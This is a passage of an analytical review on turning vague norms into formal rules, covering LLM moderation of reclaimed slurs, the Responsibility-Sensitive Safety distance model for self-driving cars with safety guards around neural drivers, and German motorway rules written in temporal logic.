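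Chance and Chang conclude that definitions changed the models' justifications more than their decisions. With the short prompt, the models explained reclaimed uses of the b-word with terms such as "affectionately" and "playful". With the longer prompt, explanations for all three slurs converged on "identity", "camaraderie" and "pride", which came from the supplied definition. "Reclamatory", another word from the prompt, even became the most characteristic term in explanations of why a use of the n-word was derogatory. This borrowing may indicate shallow reasoning, but a careful human reviewer would also cite the definition when explaining a decision. Chance and Chang accept that word counts cannot establish how deeply the models reason.

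The audited models are well behind current ones, which probably interpret tone and slang much better. There is little evidence on newer models. The English score of 0.64 in the MultiPRIDE competition came from a system that used Claude 4.5 Haiku. Badhe and Tiwari (2026), in *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, tested three newer models on HateXplain posts with only a written policy in the prompt. Among posts that mentioned one of eight groups but were not hate speech, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrongly labelled 41% as hate speech, Gemma 4 labelled 49% and GLM-5.2 labelled 55%. Few of those posts may have contained reclaimed slurs, and none of these models is among the strongest available.

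### Learning the exceptions from past decisions

Badhe and Tiwari's remedy is to leave the official policy alone and learn a separate playbook of exceptions. In their method, LEDGER, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite first classifies 480 labelled posts using the policy. A stronger model, Gemini 4 Argon, studies the mistakes and writes about ten rules, each with a trigger and an exclusion:

Applies(rule, post) ↔ Trigger(post) ∧ ¬Exclusion(post)

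Within each section of the policy, the smaller model checks exception rules before violation rules and cites the rule it used. LEDGER then counts how many mistakes each rule fixed and how many correct decisions it overturned. It locks a rule only if the rule is right at least 80% of the time, both overall and on the decisions it changed. It sends most of the other rules back for rewriting and deletes the unused or harmful ones.

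On 500 new HateXplain posts, the playbook raised macro-F1 from 0.59 to 0.68. It fixed 79 mistakes and introduced 37. Of the 137 posts that mentioned one of the eight groups but were not hate speech, the model wrongly labelled 56 as hate speech with the policy alone and 23 with the playbook. This is a substantial gain over the policy alone, although many of HateXplain's labels are doubtful.

The rule about reclaimed words contributed little. It labels a post normal if reclaimed words or identity labels appear in "benign in-group camaraderie", self-reference, casual commentary or a reply condemning bigotry, unless the post expresses hostility, exclusion or degradation towards a group. A model that sees only the text still has to infer whether the author is in the group and whether the use is benign, which is most of what the rule was supposed to decide. The smaller model cited the rule for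 54 training posts and was right about 39 of them, but the plain policy had already given the right answer for 24 of those 39. The rule therefore fixed 15 mistakes, but it also caused 10, so LEDGER never locked it.

It also removed none of the false hate speech labels on training posts about the eight groups. Two other rules removed 22 of those labels by downgrading casual insults and abrasive complaints from "hate speech" to "offensive". Those rules may be sensible, but they concern the severity of an insult and have little to do with reclamation.

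On posts about black people, Gemini's playbook reduced false hate speech labels from 14 to 8 of 23, but a playbook written by Claude Opus 5.5 left the number at 14. On another dataset, Social Bias Frames, the plain policy had mostly missed implied bias, so LEDGER learned more rules for finding violations. Macro-F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.74, but false hate speech labels on posts mentioning the groups also rose, from 2 to 5 of 27. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a learned playbook can also make labeling stricter for these posts.

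A platform could instead show the model similar past decisions. Mazzoni and Failla tried this in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026), retrieving the five most similar earlier posts and their verdicts for each new post. This generally helped Jev, the decision model that also appears in HateDecide, but did not consistently help Laya. They did not test reclaimed slurs, where the method has an obvious weakness because it measures similarity between messages. The closest precedent for an outsider's attack might be the same sentence from an insider, with the opposite verdict.

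### Leaving the judgement to a community

In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue that better prompts can't solve the problem. They see moderation as a form of community government, in which people discuss hard cases, hear appeals and revise the rules as their language changes. A model is trained on past language, so it may miss a recent change in how a group uses a word. Volunteers who stop applying their own rules lose the expertise needed to revise them, and may start rewriting the rules to suit the model. Because a model cannot take responsibility for a decision, Neumann and colleagues want AI only to assist people.

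They also doubt that a platform's prompt has as much authority as it seems to. The model's developer has its own instructions, which rank above the platform's. A stricter instruction that the platform cannot see could therefore override its exception for reclaimed slurs.

They offer an argument rather than an experiment, and the IYKYK results are a problem for it because community members disagreed so much. On whether to report an insider's post as hate speech, alpha was only 0.17 to 0.20 for the three slurs. Chance and colleagues recruited the annotators through networks for black, queer and women AI researchers, so the annotators probably had more in common than a random sample of each community would. A platform therefore can't get a reliable answer just by asking a few members to vote.

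But the annotators worked alone, whereas Neumann and colleagues defend discussion. One post used the b-word about people who wanted "a lemonade moment". One annotator took this as a reference to Beyoncé, another thought it was nonsense, and they gave the post opposite labels. They might have settled that disagreement quickly by talking. Other disagreements would probably remain, because annotators said in interviews that their views of these words came from their upbringing and experience. Dorn and colleagues' annotators agreed much more, perhaps because they had a written definition, which suggests that a community may need explicit rules as well as discussion.

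As a compromise, Chance and Chang propose that platforms automate only the categories where the speaker's identity doesn't matter and send the rest to people. This helps only if those people have information the model lacks. A paid reviewer with a few seconds to decide and no information about the speaker is missing the same arguments as the model, but a volunteer who runs a small forum may know the speaker.

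Even when nobody knows the author, it helps to know the forum. Suppose insiders write a share q of the posts that contain sentences like those in Dorn and colleagues' dataset. The probability that such a post is harmful is then:

0.155q + 0.824(1 − q)

This is above one half only if q is below about 0.48. If wrongly deleting a post is as bad as wrongly leaving one up, a forum should by default leave these posts up when insiders write most of them and delete them when outsiders do. Moderators can estimate q for a whole forum without recording anyone's identity. A platform that applies one default everywhere will have the wrong default for some of its communities.

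## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: reasonable care as a distance formula

Drivers, like moderators, have to act without knowing what the people around them intend. The law requires them to take reasonable care, and a court decides afterwards whether they did, but a driverless car needs a standard it can apply before an accident happens. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a company that develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, tried to write such a standard in formulas. They called their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) and presented it as one interpretation of the duty of care, the tort-law duty to take reasonable care when doing something that could harm others.

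Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted their interpretation of reasonable care to match how people understand the duty, to let a car drive without blocking traffic, and to be simple enough that engineers could prove a car follows it. The usual alternative was to show that a car is safe by counting the miles it drives. Human driving causes roughly one death per million hours, and they thought society would expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Showing this on the road would take about 30 billion miles, and the count would start again after every change to the planning software.

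### Why "no accident" cannot be the definition

If an action is safe only when no accident can follow from it, a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway has no safe actions. With other cars in front, behind and on both sides, it can't escape if one of them steers into it, so cars could only satisfy this definition by staying off the road.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore aimed for a car that never causes an accident and that can make up for the reasonable mistakes of others. Human drivers already work this way. They assume that the car ahead may brake hard, but not that it will stop dead, and nobody could drive without some assumption of this kind. RSS writes the assumptions down. It starts from five common-sense rules:

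1. Never run into the vehicle ahead.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Wait for others to give you right of way instead of taking it.
4. Be careful when something blocks your view.
5. Prevent an accident whenever you can do so without bringing about a different one.

"Recklessly" and "careful" are as vague as "reasonable", so the rules are only a starting point. Under the third rule, a driver with a green light and plenty of room still has to brake for a car that has run a red light and is stuck in the junction. It would therefore be wrong to formalise blame for a crash at a junction as always falling on whoever has the red light.

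### The following distance

The first rule shows the method most clearly. Two cars drive in the same direction in one lane, the rear car at speed v_r and the front car at v_f. How large must the gap be for the rear car to avoid a collision, whatever the front car reasonably does? The answer depends on four numbers:

- ρ, the rear car's response time
- a, the most it might accelerate during that time
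- b, the braking it guarantees afterwards
- B, the hardest braking to expect from the front car

In the worst case, the front car brakes at B just as the rear car is accelerating at a. Before the rear car responds, it covers v_r ρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + ρa. A car that brakes at a constant rate needs its speed squared, divided by twice that rate, to stop. The rear car therefore travels another (v_r + ρa)² / 2b, while the front car travels v_f² / 2B. The gap has to cover the difference:

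d_min = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + ρa)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

If the result is negative, the minimum is zero. The table shows the calculation for two sets of values, with both cars at 30 m/s (108 km/h).

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Response time ρ | 1 s | 0.5 s |
| Acceleration a | 3 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| Own braking b | 4 m/s² | 6 m/s² |
| Front car's braking B | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² |
| Distance covered before braking | 31.5 m | 15.3 m |
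| Speed when braking starts | 33 m/s | 31 m/s |
| Rear car's braking distance | 136.1 m | 80.1 m |
| Front car's braking distance | 56.3 m | 56.3 m |
| Minimum gap | 111.4 m | 39.1 m |

The first gap is 3.7 seconds of driving and the second is 1.3 seconds. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues observe that motorway drivers often keep much less than 45 metres at this speed. The same proof of safety holds for both sets of values, so it doesn't establish whether 39 metres is reasonable care or tailgating. Someone still has to judge what is reasonable when choosing the four parameters. Hart made the same point about the features that define a vehicle.

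### Danger, proper response and blame

In a single lane, a situation is dangerous when the gap is smaller than d_min. The proper response is the set of rules each car must then follow. For the first ρ seconds, the rear car may do anything except accelerate faster than a. After that it must brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Once stopped, it may not set off while the situation is dangerous. The front car's only duty is not to brake harder than B.

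On a wider road, cars can also be too close sideways:

Dangerous ↔ TooCloseLengthways ∧ TooCloseSideways

Two cars side by side in neighbouring lanes are always too close lengthways, but this is harmless until one drifts towards the other. The proper response depends on which distance became unsafe last. If it was the sideways distance, the drifting car must stop moving sideways, and a car holding its lane already meets this requirement. If it was the lengthways distance, the car behind must brake. The rule also gives "cut in recklessly" an exact meaning, which is to make the sideways distance unsafe by moving across with too little room. The driver who does this is the one who must respond.

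An agent is responsible for an accident if it failed to make the proper response in the dangerous situation that led to it. In most rear-end collisions the rear driver is responsible, but there are exceptions. Suppose a stationary car reverses quickly into a parking space and hits the car that had stopped behind it. RSS treats the two cars as driving towards each other. Both must brake, and the one going the wrong way along the lane must brake harder.

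The fifth rule also requires the car to make up for other drivers' failures. If another driver doesn't respond properly, and the car can manoeuvre to prevent the collision while respecting its duties to everyone else, it must do so.

### What the proof establishes

The proof for a single lane is an induction over time, starting from any moment when the gap is safe. If the gap stays safe, the cars never touch. If it does not, then at the first moment it becomes unsafe, it is still just large enough for the rear car to respond and stop. The rear car therefore either regains a safe gap or stops without hitting anything. It may not set off again until the gap is safe, and the same argument then applies.

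When several cars are nearby, each car works out the limit that every neighbour places on its acceleration and obeys the strictest one. This works only because the limits never contradict each other. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered what would happen if a front car also had to speed up a little when another car approached fast from behind. A car with a braking vehicle ahead and a fast one behind would then have to brake and accelerate at once, so they left this duty out of the basic rules.

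They extend the argument to junctions, pedestrians and hidden road users, and conclude that if everyone follows the rules, no collisions can occur, a result they call "utopia". They assume that each car knows the position and speed of everything it can see, that it can brake at b, and that nobody brakes harder than B. If a front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed maximum of 8, it stops in 11 fewer metres, and a rear car that kept exactly 39 metres behind might hit it.

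Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, found that researchers had barely examined the model's logical foundations and that even its terms varied from paper to paper. He defines a rule as a pair (C, P), where C is a condition the car can check from present positions and speeds, such as "the gap exceeds d_min", and P is the proper response. Starting P whenever C holds must not lead to a collision, and P must follow the five common-sense rules. The first requirement keeps the car safe if others behave responsibly, and the second lets others rely on the car to behave responsibly too.

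Hasuo proves the first requirement for the single-lane case. He argues for the second only informally, because the five rules have no formal definition, so getting from the formula back to "reasonable care" still depends on human judgement. He also needed an assumption that isn't in any of the five rules: that the front car won't stop instantly, for example because a comet has hit it.

His version of the proof also shows that the formula can fail unless the front car's hardest braking is greater than the rear car's guaranteed braking (b < B). Suppose a rear car at 30 m/s has no response delay and brakes at 8 m/s², while the front car is travelling at 20 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s². The formula gives a minimum gap of 6.25 metres, which is correct for the positions where the cars would stop. But the gap would need to shrink by 12.5 metres in the first two and a half seconds, while both cars are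 still moving, so they would collide. This matters in practice because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest a higher value of b for robotic cars, which can brake more effectively than a typical human driver.

For a stricter check, Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, put the model into KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. They verified the lengthways rules for cars driving in the same direction and towards each other. The proof needed an invariant, which is a statement that stays true through every cycle of the controller:

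x_r + v_r² / 2b ≤ x_f + v_f² / 2B

Here x_r and x_f are the cars' positions. The invariant means that if both cars braked now, the rear one at b and the front one at B, the rear car would stop at or behind the front car's stopping position. Strauss and Mitsch also had to give stopped cars an explicit option to stay stopped. The prover could not finish the arithmetic in reasonable time, so they split it into smaller steps by hand.

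They also proved, for the first time, that d_min is the smallest safe gap. If the rear car starts even slightly closer, some permitted behaviour leads to a crash. Any excess caution must therefore come from the parameters or from the choice to plan for the worst case. The sideways rules remain unverified because the lengthways proofs rely on a car coming to a stop before it reverses, and a car can reverse its sideways motion without stopping first.

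Machine-checking a proof does not prevent errors in the published text. Strauss and Mitsch's paper has ½a where the formula should have ½aρ². With ½a, their theorem would be false for response times above one second, so the version in the prover presumably has ½aρ².

### Who should choose the numbers

Raising B makes the assumptions more likely to hold but lengthens the gap. If B were infinite, the rear car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, and the gap under the first set of values would grow from 111 metres to 168. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore wanted regulators to set the parameters, with different values for wet or icy roads. Weast (2020), who worked at Mobileye's owner, Intel, adds in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* that the balance between safety and usefulness is cultural, and that what counts as a safe distance may differ between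 Germany and Italy.

In April 2022, the engineering body IEEE published IEEE 2846-2022, a standard on such assumptions. According to IEEE's working group, it lists the minimum assumptions about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users that developers must consider in their safety models for a set of driving scenarios. The hardest braking to expect from the car ahead is an assumption of this type. The standard is meant to be technology-neutral, so developers don't have to use RSS. It doesn't cover errors in perception and prediction, and it doesn't guarantee that the whole system is safe.

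The assumptions still need values. IEEE (2024) followed up with recommended practice 3321, which describes how to find values suited to a scenario, update them as the scenario develops and validate the choice. Because this is guidance for developers, much of the decision about what is reasonable seems to stay with the company whose car is being assessed.

Common values are preferable partly because a company that picks its own parameters also decides when its cars are to blame. The safety proof also holds only if the values are compatible. If one maker assumes that nobody brakes harder than 8 m/s² and another lets its cars brake at 10 m/s², two cars can follow their own makers' rules and still collide. Human drivers are a harder case because none of them has promised to stay below any particular braking limit B.

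### Caution, hidden pedestrians and faulty sensors

A car that plans for the worst case may leave such large gaps that other drivers keep moving into them. Weast replies that it need only plan for the *foreseeable* worst case. To rule out every possible rear-end collision, it would have to assume that the car ahead could brake like a race car, and it would annoy everyone behind it. This is fair, but it shortens the gap by leaving some physically possible events out of the guarantee. Hasuo mentions a better way to shorten it, letting the car swerve as well as brake in an emergency. That makes a smaller gap safe without ignoring more of what other drivers might do.

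The same formulas apply to pedestrians, with different values. For a pedestrian standing in a residential street, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume a response time of half a second and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s², so the car must be able to stay at least 50 centimetres away. For someone running at 10 km/h, they give a distance of about 15 metres, but their formula with those values gives only about 5.

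Priority matters more than these distances. On a typical residential street, pedestrians have priority and cars must yield. Beside a fast road with a pavement, the car may assume that people will stay on the pavement. If someone steps out when the car is too close to stop, the car is not responsible. If they step out at a safe distance, the car must brake, because having priority does not entitle it to keep going when someone fails to yield.

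Hidden road users are harder to handle, because the car may be in danger without detecting it. If the car had to allow for something emerging from every hidden spot at any possible speed, it could never pull out past a building. RSS therefore sets limits on how fast a hidden vehicle or pedestrian can reasonably be expected to move. A car passing a parked van, for example, need not allow for a child running out faster than the limit. Choosing that limit is another judgement about reasonable care, and probably a more contentious one than choosing how hard the car ahead might brake.

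Hidden vehicles can also leave a crash with nobody clearly responsible. Suppose a car follows another at a safe distance, and the leader swerves at the last moment to avoid a hidden stationary vehicle. The follower is entitled to assume that the leader is keeping a safe distance from whatever is ahead. If the follower has no room to swerve, it hits the stationary vehicle even though it obeyed the rules, and the leader, which broke them, is not in the collision.

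All of this assumes that the car perceives the road correctly, because a correct formula can give a wrong answer if the distance put into it is wrong. Weast argues that only errors that change the car's proper response matter, so missing an object 50 metres off the road should not count as a failure. For the errors that do matter, he proposes two sensing systems that could each drive the car alone, one with cameras and the other with radar and lidar (laser ranging). If each failed dangerously once in 10,000 hours, independently of the other, both would fail together about once in 100 million hours.

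That figure depends heavily on the two systems failing independently. If one failure in a hundred had a cause that affected both systems, such as heavy snow, they would fail together about once in a million hours, a hundred times as often. Testing each system separately for 10,000 hours would not reveal this.

### Blameless but not safe

A car that is never to blame could still be in many accidents. Weast writes that a car may brake if a sensor reports an object that isn't there, but that this won't cause a crash if other drivers keep a safe distance. He notes in the same article that human drivers often follow too closely. A car that regularly brakes for objects that aren't there would therefore be hit from behind fairly often, and under RSS the following driver would be responsible each time. The duty to avoid accidents doesn't prevent this, because the car's sensors indicate that the road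 ahead is blocked.

Defenders of RSS can point out that it requires a car to do more than avoid blame. The fifth rule obliges a car to compensate for other people's mistakes, and Weast uses a junction to show that RSS is stricter than the traffic code. A driver with a green light who drives into someone running a red has broken no traffic law but has broken the third rule of RSS. This answers the objection that the model lets a car insist on its rights, but responsibility still doesn't measure harm. A regulator would also need to count collisions, including those in which the car was blameless.

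Responsibility in the model also differs from legal liability. Hasuo hopes RSS will help settle who is liable, since unclear liability deters manufacturers. A record showing that the car followed the formula would be good evidence of care. But a court could decide that the parameters were carelessly chosen, or apply a broader test, such as Britain's standard of a careful and competent driver.

### Guards around learned drivers

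Complying with RSS at every moment requires a rule for every kind of situation, and Hasuo expects the number of situations to be huge. Proving anything about a driving system that contains neural networks is also very hard. He recommends leaving this complex system unproved and putting a simple guard around it. The complex system drives as long as a safety condition holds. When the condition is about to fail, the guard switches to a basic controller that carries out the proper response, and it can switch back once the situation is safe. In situations that no rule covers, the complex system drives on a best-effort basis.

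*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard for TFv6, a neural network that turns camera, radar and lidar data into throttle, brake and steering commands. The guard checks each command against five rules, which cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians and steering at speed. If a command breaks a rule, the guard sends the nearest permitted command instead. For example, if the network's command includes some throttle when the obstacle rule requires light braking, the guard substitutes light braking and leaves the steering command unchanged.

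The obstacle rule uses a simplified RSS distance that leaves out acceleration during the response time. With the second set of values above, this distance is about 34 metres instead of 39. The guard partly makes up for this by blocking the throttle whenever an obstacle on the path isn't clearly pulling away.

In simulation, Patiño Idarraga and colleagues tested the guard on 100 routes with unfamiliar hazards, such as an animal on the road.

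| Unfamiliar routes | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Routes completed cleanly | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Collisions with pedestrians | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Collisions with fixed objects | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| Collisions with vehicles | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Penalties for driving too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |

The guard also caused more routes to run out of time. On familiar versions of the same routes, where the network already drove well, clean completions fell slightly, from 93.3% to 92.3%. Both drawbacks reflect the excessive caution that critics would expect. The safety gain is substantial, although the unguarded scores come from a public leaderboard rather than the same set of runs. The guard can only restrict what the network proposes, so when the network planned a path into the oncoming lane, the guard could stop the car but could not find another path. It also depends on the network's own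 sensors and object detection, so it cannot respond to a hazard that none of them detects.

A guard can also restrict where a car does its computing. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz, 2026) describes a system, tested in simulation and on a real car, in which a remote server can take over the planning. This saves energy but adds a wireless delay to the response time ρ. With the second set of values, raising ρ from 0.5 to 1 second increases the minimum gap from 39 to 60 metres.

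Dehler and colleagues therefore calculate the safe distance for both response times. The server may plan as long as the gap is safe even with the longer delay. If the gap is shorter than that but still leaves time to switch back and respond locally, the situation is "guarded", and the car gets its own planner ready. If the gap shrinks further, the car takes over and makes the proper response.

Some experimental cars use language models that take in camera images and answer questions about what to do next. GuardAD, which Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *GUARDAD*, designed for them, uses logical predicates in place of distances. One of its rules is that if a cyclist ahead is approaching, the car must slow down or stop:

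CyclistAheadApproaching → Decelerate ∨ Stop

GuardAD also uses the last few moments of driving, so it can detect a danger that is still developing. If the proposed action breaks a rule, it sends the model the constraint that applies and prompts it again. Across three driving models, the average accident rate on a set of dangerous scenes fell from 69% to 37%. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged from the answers whether an accident would follow, so these rates don't count actual crashes. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues' guard replaces a forbidden command itself, which is the main attraction of an RSS guard. GuardAD instead relies on the same model to give a better answer the second time, and nothing in the logic ensures that it will.

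## German motorway rules in temporal logic

The designers of RSS chose its five common-sense rules themselves, but a car on a German motorway has to obey traffic law. A group of computer scientists at the Technical University of Munich has been writing that law in logic since the mid-2010s. *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020) presents the group's nine motorway rules, which cover topics including following distance, speed, braking, passing on the right and keeping a lane free for emergency vehicles.

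They argue that traffic rules are imprecise because courts must be able to decide cases with little evidence. A driverless car records its own motion and the traffic around it, so exact rules make sense for it. But even a good recording doesn't settle how a rule applies to a case nobody foresaw, which was Hart's concern.

### From statute to formula

Maierhofer and colleagues work in four steps. They first collect the legal sources: the German road traffic regulations (StVO), the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions, a legal commentary and advice from lawyers. They then restate each rule in concrete terms and specify when it applies. One section of the StVO can produce several rules. Section 4(1), for example, covers both the distance to the car ahead and hard braking. Because the restatement is in ordinary language, lawyers can check it against the law for human drivers.

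The third step defines predicates such as "in the same lane", which several rules can share. The last step combines these predicates in metric temporal logic, which adds time limits to operators such as "always" and "once".

The distance rule is a good example of the result. In words, a car must stay far enough behind the vehicles in its lane to avoid a collision even if they suddenly stop. If another vehicle cuts in and takes up the gap, the car gets a fixed time to restore it. With x for the car and y for another vehicle:

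always ( SameLane(x, y) ∧ InFront(y, x) ∧ ¬ once within 3 s ( CutIn(y, x) ∧ previously ¬CutIn(y, x) ) → SafeGap(x, y) )

The inner bracket is true when y is cutting in now but was not a moment earlier, which marks the start of the manoeuvre. For three seconds after that, x is exempt from the rule. A driver who moves into a small gap behind someone else gets no grace period.

### Braking without a reason

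The ban on hard braking took the group two attempts. Rizaldi and Althoff (2015), in *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles*, started from the Vienna Convention, and paraphrased its rule as a duty to brake only for safety reasons and to show brake lights. They found "safety reasons" too abstract and formalised only the lights:

always ( a(x) < 0 → BrakeLightsOn(x) )

Here a(x) is the car's acceleration in m/s², which is negative when it slows down.

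Maierhofer and colleagues took on the harder half. In their restatement, a car may not brake abruptly without reason, and braking is acceptable in three cases:

- No vehicle is ahead, and the car brakes no harder than a threshold.
- A vehicle is ahead, and the car does not brake harder than that vehicle by more than the threshold.
- The gap to a vehicle ahead in the same lane is already unsafe.

All other braking is unnecessary. The threshold for "abruptly" is −2 m/s². Maierhofer and colleagues list it among their "user-defined parameters" and give no legal source for it. Braking at this rate is fairly gentle. A car travelling at 130 km/h would take 18 seconds and about 326 metres to stop.

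*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), which uses temporal logic to create dangerous test scenes, sets the threshold for hard braking at 3.5 m/s² and for observable braking at 2 m/s². Even observable braking must last 0.4 seconds, because jitter in the simulated motion kept triggering a test that checked only a single instant. The Munich formula has no minimum duration, so one faulty measurement can count as a violation.

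### An implication in the wrong place

The rule itself is short: always ¬UnnecessaryBraking(x). The difficulty is in the predicate. Let Ahead(y, x) mean that y is in front of x in the same lane. In simplified notation, the published definition is:

UnnecessaryBraking(x) ↔ ( a(x) < 0 → ( ¬∃y ( Ahead(y, x) ∧ a(x) < −2 ) ∨ ∃y ( Ahead(y, x) ∧ SafeGap(x, y) ∧ a(x) − a(y) < −2 ) ) )

An implication is true whenever its condition is false. Whenever a car isn't braking, such as when it holds a steady speed, a(x) < 0 is false, so the whole right-hand side is true and the car counts as braking unnecessarily, which breaks the rule.

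The brackets cause another problem. By the usual convention, "there is no y" applies to everything in its bracket, including a(x) < −2. If x brakes gently, that condition is false for every y, so no such y exists and gentle braking also counts as unnecessary.

| Situation | Intended result | Published formula |
|---|---|---|
| Steady speed, empty lane | allowed | forbidden |
| Braking at 1 m/s², empty lane | allowed | forbidden |
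| Braking at 4 m/s², empty lane | forbidden | forbidden |
| Braking at 4 m/s², safe gap, vehicle ahead at steady speed | forbidden | forbidden |
| Braking at 4 m/s², safe gap, vehicle ahead braking at 3 m/s² | allowed | allowed |
| Braking at 4 m/s², vehicle ahead too close | allowed | allowed |

Read literally, a rule against hard braking permits nothing except hard braking behind another vehicle.

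This error is almost certainly only in the published formula. Maierhofer and colleagues report that 94.9% of the vehicles they tested complied, but a vehicle could satisfy the formula as published only by braking for the whole recording. A later paper from the group, *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Mair and colleagues, 2025), also suggests this. It leaves the rule out because a planner can follow it easily and violations are rare, which would be false of the published formula.

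The mistake is an easy one to make. In the brake-light rule the arrow is correct, because that formula states a duty, and a car that isn't braking fulfils it. UnnecessaryBraking describes a violation, so it has to be false of a car that isn't braking, and that requires AND:

UnnecessaryBraking(x) ↔ a(x) < 0 ∧ ( ( ¬∃y Ahead(y, x) ∧ a(x) < −2 ) ∨ ∃y ( Ahead(y, x) ∧ SafeGap(x, y) ∧ a(x) − a(y) < −2 ) )

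A lawyer who checked the restatement in words would have found nothing wrong with it, because the error came in the next step, in notation that few lawyers read. An engineer who built a monitor from the published definition would notice the error as soon as a car drove past at constant speed.

The repaired version still departs from the wording in places. "Ahead" covers every vehicle further up the lane, not just the next one. Suppose the car directly in front is much too close, so x brakes hard, as the third case allows. If another car is cruising 200 metres further on, that car satisfies the second half of the formula, and the braking becomes a violation. The test of relative braking can also count a barely noticeable slowdown as abrupt. For example, if x decelerates at 0.5 m/s² while the vehicle ahead accelerates at 2 m/s², the difference is −2.5 m/s², which meets the test.

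A more serious gap is that the formula defines reasons for braking too narrowly. The StVO forbids a driver with others behind from braking hard without a compelling reason. In the formula, only vehicles ahead in the same lane can provide that reason, which excludes a deer, a fallen load or a car about to swerve across. The formula also omits the condition that someone is behind. Programmers can add a predicate for deer, but "compelling reason" also covers cases they don't think to include.

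### Numbers for the other vague terms

The other rules needed numbers as well.

| Term | Test |
|---|---|
| Slightly higher speed than the vehicle to the left | less than 5.55 m/s (20 km/h) faster |
| Congestion | at least 3 vehicles ahead in the lane at 2.78 m/s (10 km/h) or less |
| Slow-moving traffic | the same, at 8.33 m/s (30 km/h) or less |
| Queue of vehicles | the same, at 16.67 m/s (60 km/h) or less |
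| Impeding the traffic flow | at least 15 m/s (54 km/h) below the permitted or suggested speed |
| Recovering from a cut-in | within 3 s |
| Road broad enough for an emergency lane | at least 7 m |

Most of these values look reasonable for ordinary traffic, but some have strange effects in edge cases. For example, drivers in congestion must move aside to leave a lane for emergency vehicles, but a car counts as being in congestion only if three slow vehicles are ahead of it. The first three cars in each lane of a traffic jam are therefore exempt, even though they are the last cars an ambulance must pass if an accident caused the jam.

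German law generally forbids passing on the right. The rule formalized by Maierhofer and colleagues allows it when the traffic to the left is queuing and the passing car has only a "slightly higher speed". Huang and colleagues reused a simplified version of this rule. Their description includes the speed condition, but their formula omits it, so a car could pass a stationary queue on the right at 130 km/h and still satisfy the formula.

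### Fourteen metres at 130 km/h

SafeGap uses the RSS distance without any acceleration during the response time. Maierhofer and colleagues assume a response time of 0.3 seconds, braking of 10 m/s² for the car and 10.5 m/s² for the vehicle ahead. If both travel at 130 km/h (36.1 m/s), the minimum gap is:

36.1 × 0.3 + 36.1² / 20 − 36.1² / 21 ≈ 13.9 m

The German rule of thumb is to stay half the speedometer reading, in metres, behind the car ahead, which gives 65 metres at 130 km/h. At that speed, a human driver who needs a second to react covers 36 metres before touching the brake.

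The short gap has some legal support. *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* (Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues, 2017), whose co-authors include legal scholars from the University of Würzburg, draws on a legal commentary. It finds that the law sets no fixed distance, but that the car behind must be able to stop in time if the one ahead makes an unexpected emergency stop. Whether it can depends on the road surface, both speeds and, for human drivers, the response time. Under that test, a machine with fast reactions may follow more closely than a person.

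Even for a machine, 14 metres is enough only if the two vehicles brake almost equally well. If the follower can brake at only 8 m/s², it needs about 30 metres. The same formula can give any of these distances, so most of the legal judgement is in choosing the parameters, as it was for RSS.

### More than 2,500 recorded vehicles

Maierhofer and colleagues tested the rules on more than 2,500 vehicles, nearly all from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. Each vehicle was in view for several seconds.

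| Rule | Vehicles that complied |
|---|---|
| Safe distance | 62.9% |
| No unnecessary braking | 94.9% |
| Speed limits | 77.9% |
| Not impeding the traffic flow | 99.8% |
| Not passing on the right | 99.2% |
| No stopping | 100% |
| No reversing or U-turns | 100% |
| Emergency lane | 100% |
| All of these | 36.6% |

The recordings contain no traffic jams, so the emergency-lane rule never applied and every vehicle passed it automatically. Maierhofer and colleagues reasonably take the perfect scores as a sign that the rules don't raise false alarms, but the scores are no evidence that the rules would catch an offender. The recordings also have no access ramps, so the ninth rule, about making room for vehicles joining the motorway, needed a separate scene, in which one of the three vehicles broke it.

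Almost two thirds of the vehicles broke at least one rule. German drivers may often break the law, the parameters may be too strict, or the law may be more lenient in practice than on paper.

Overly strict parameters are unlikely to explain the safe-distance failures. The parameters assume quicker reactions and stronger brakes than most human drivers have, which makes the required gaps short. More than a third of the vehicles still failed, and more would have failed with values suited to human drivers. But some of the failures may not be tailgating. The formula requires a longer gap when the follower is faster, about 53 metres for a car at 130 km/h behind a lorry at 80. A driver who approaches the lorry and pulls out to overtake from 40 metres away briefly breaks the rule, though most people would see nothing wrong with it.

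The speed rule has no tolerance, so a lorry doing 81 km/h fails the 80 km/h limit in the same way as one doing 100. Because "always" requires a rule to hold at every moment, one violation fails the whole recording. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) instead averages each driver's compliance with the distance and speed rules over a scene, using recordings released by the driverless-car company Waymo. A brief lapse therefore counts for less than constant tailgating. A court would probably also want to know how long the following distance was too short.

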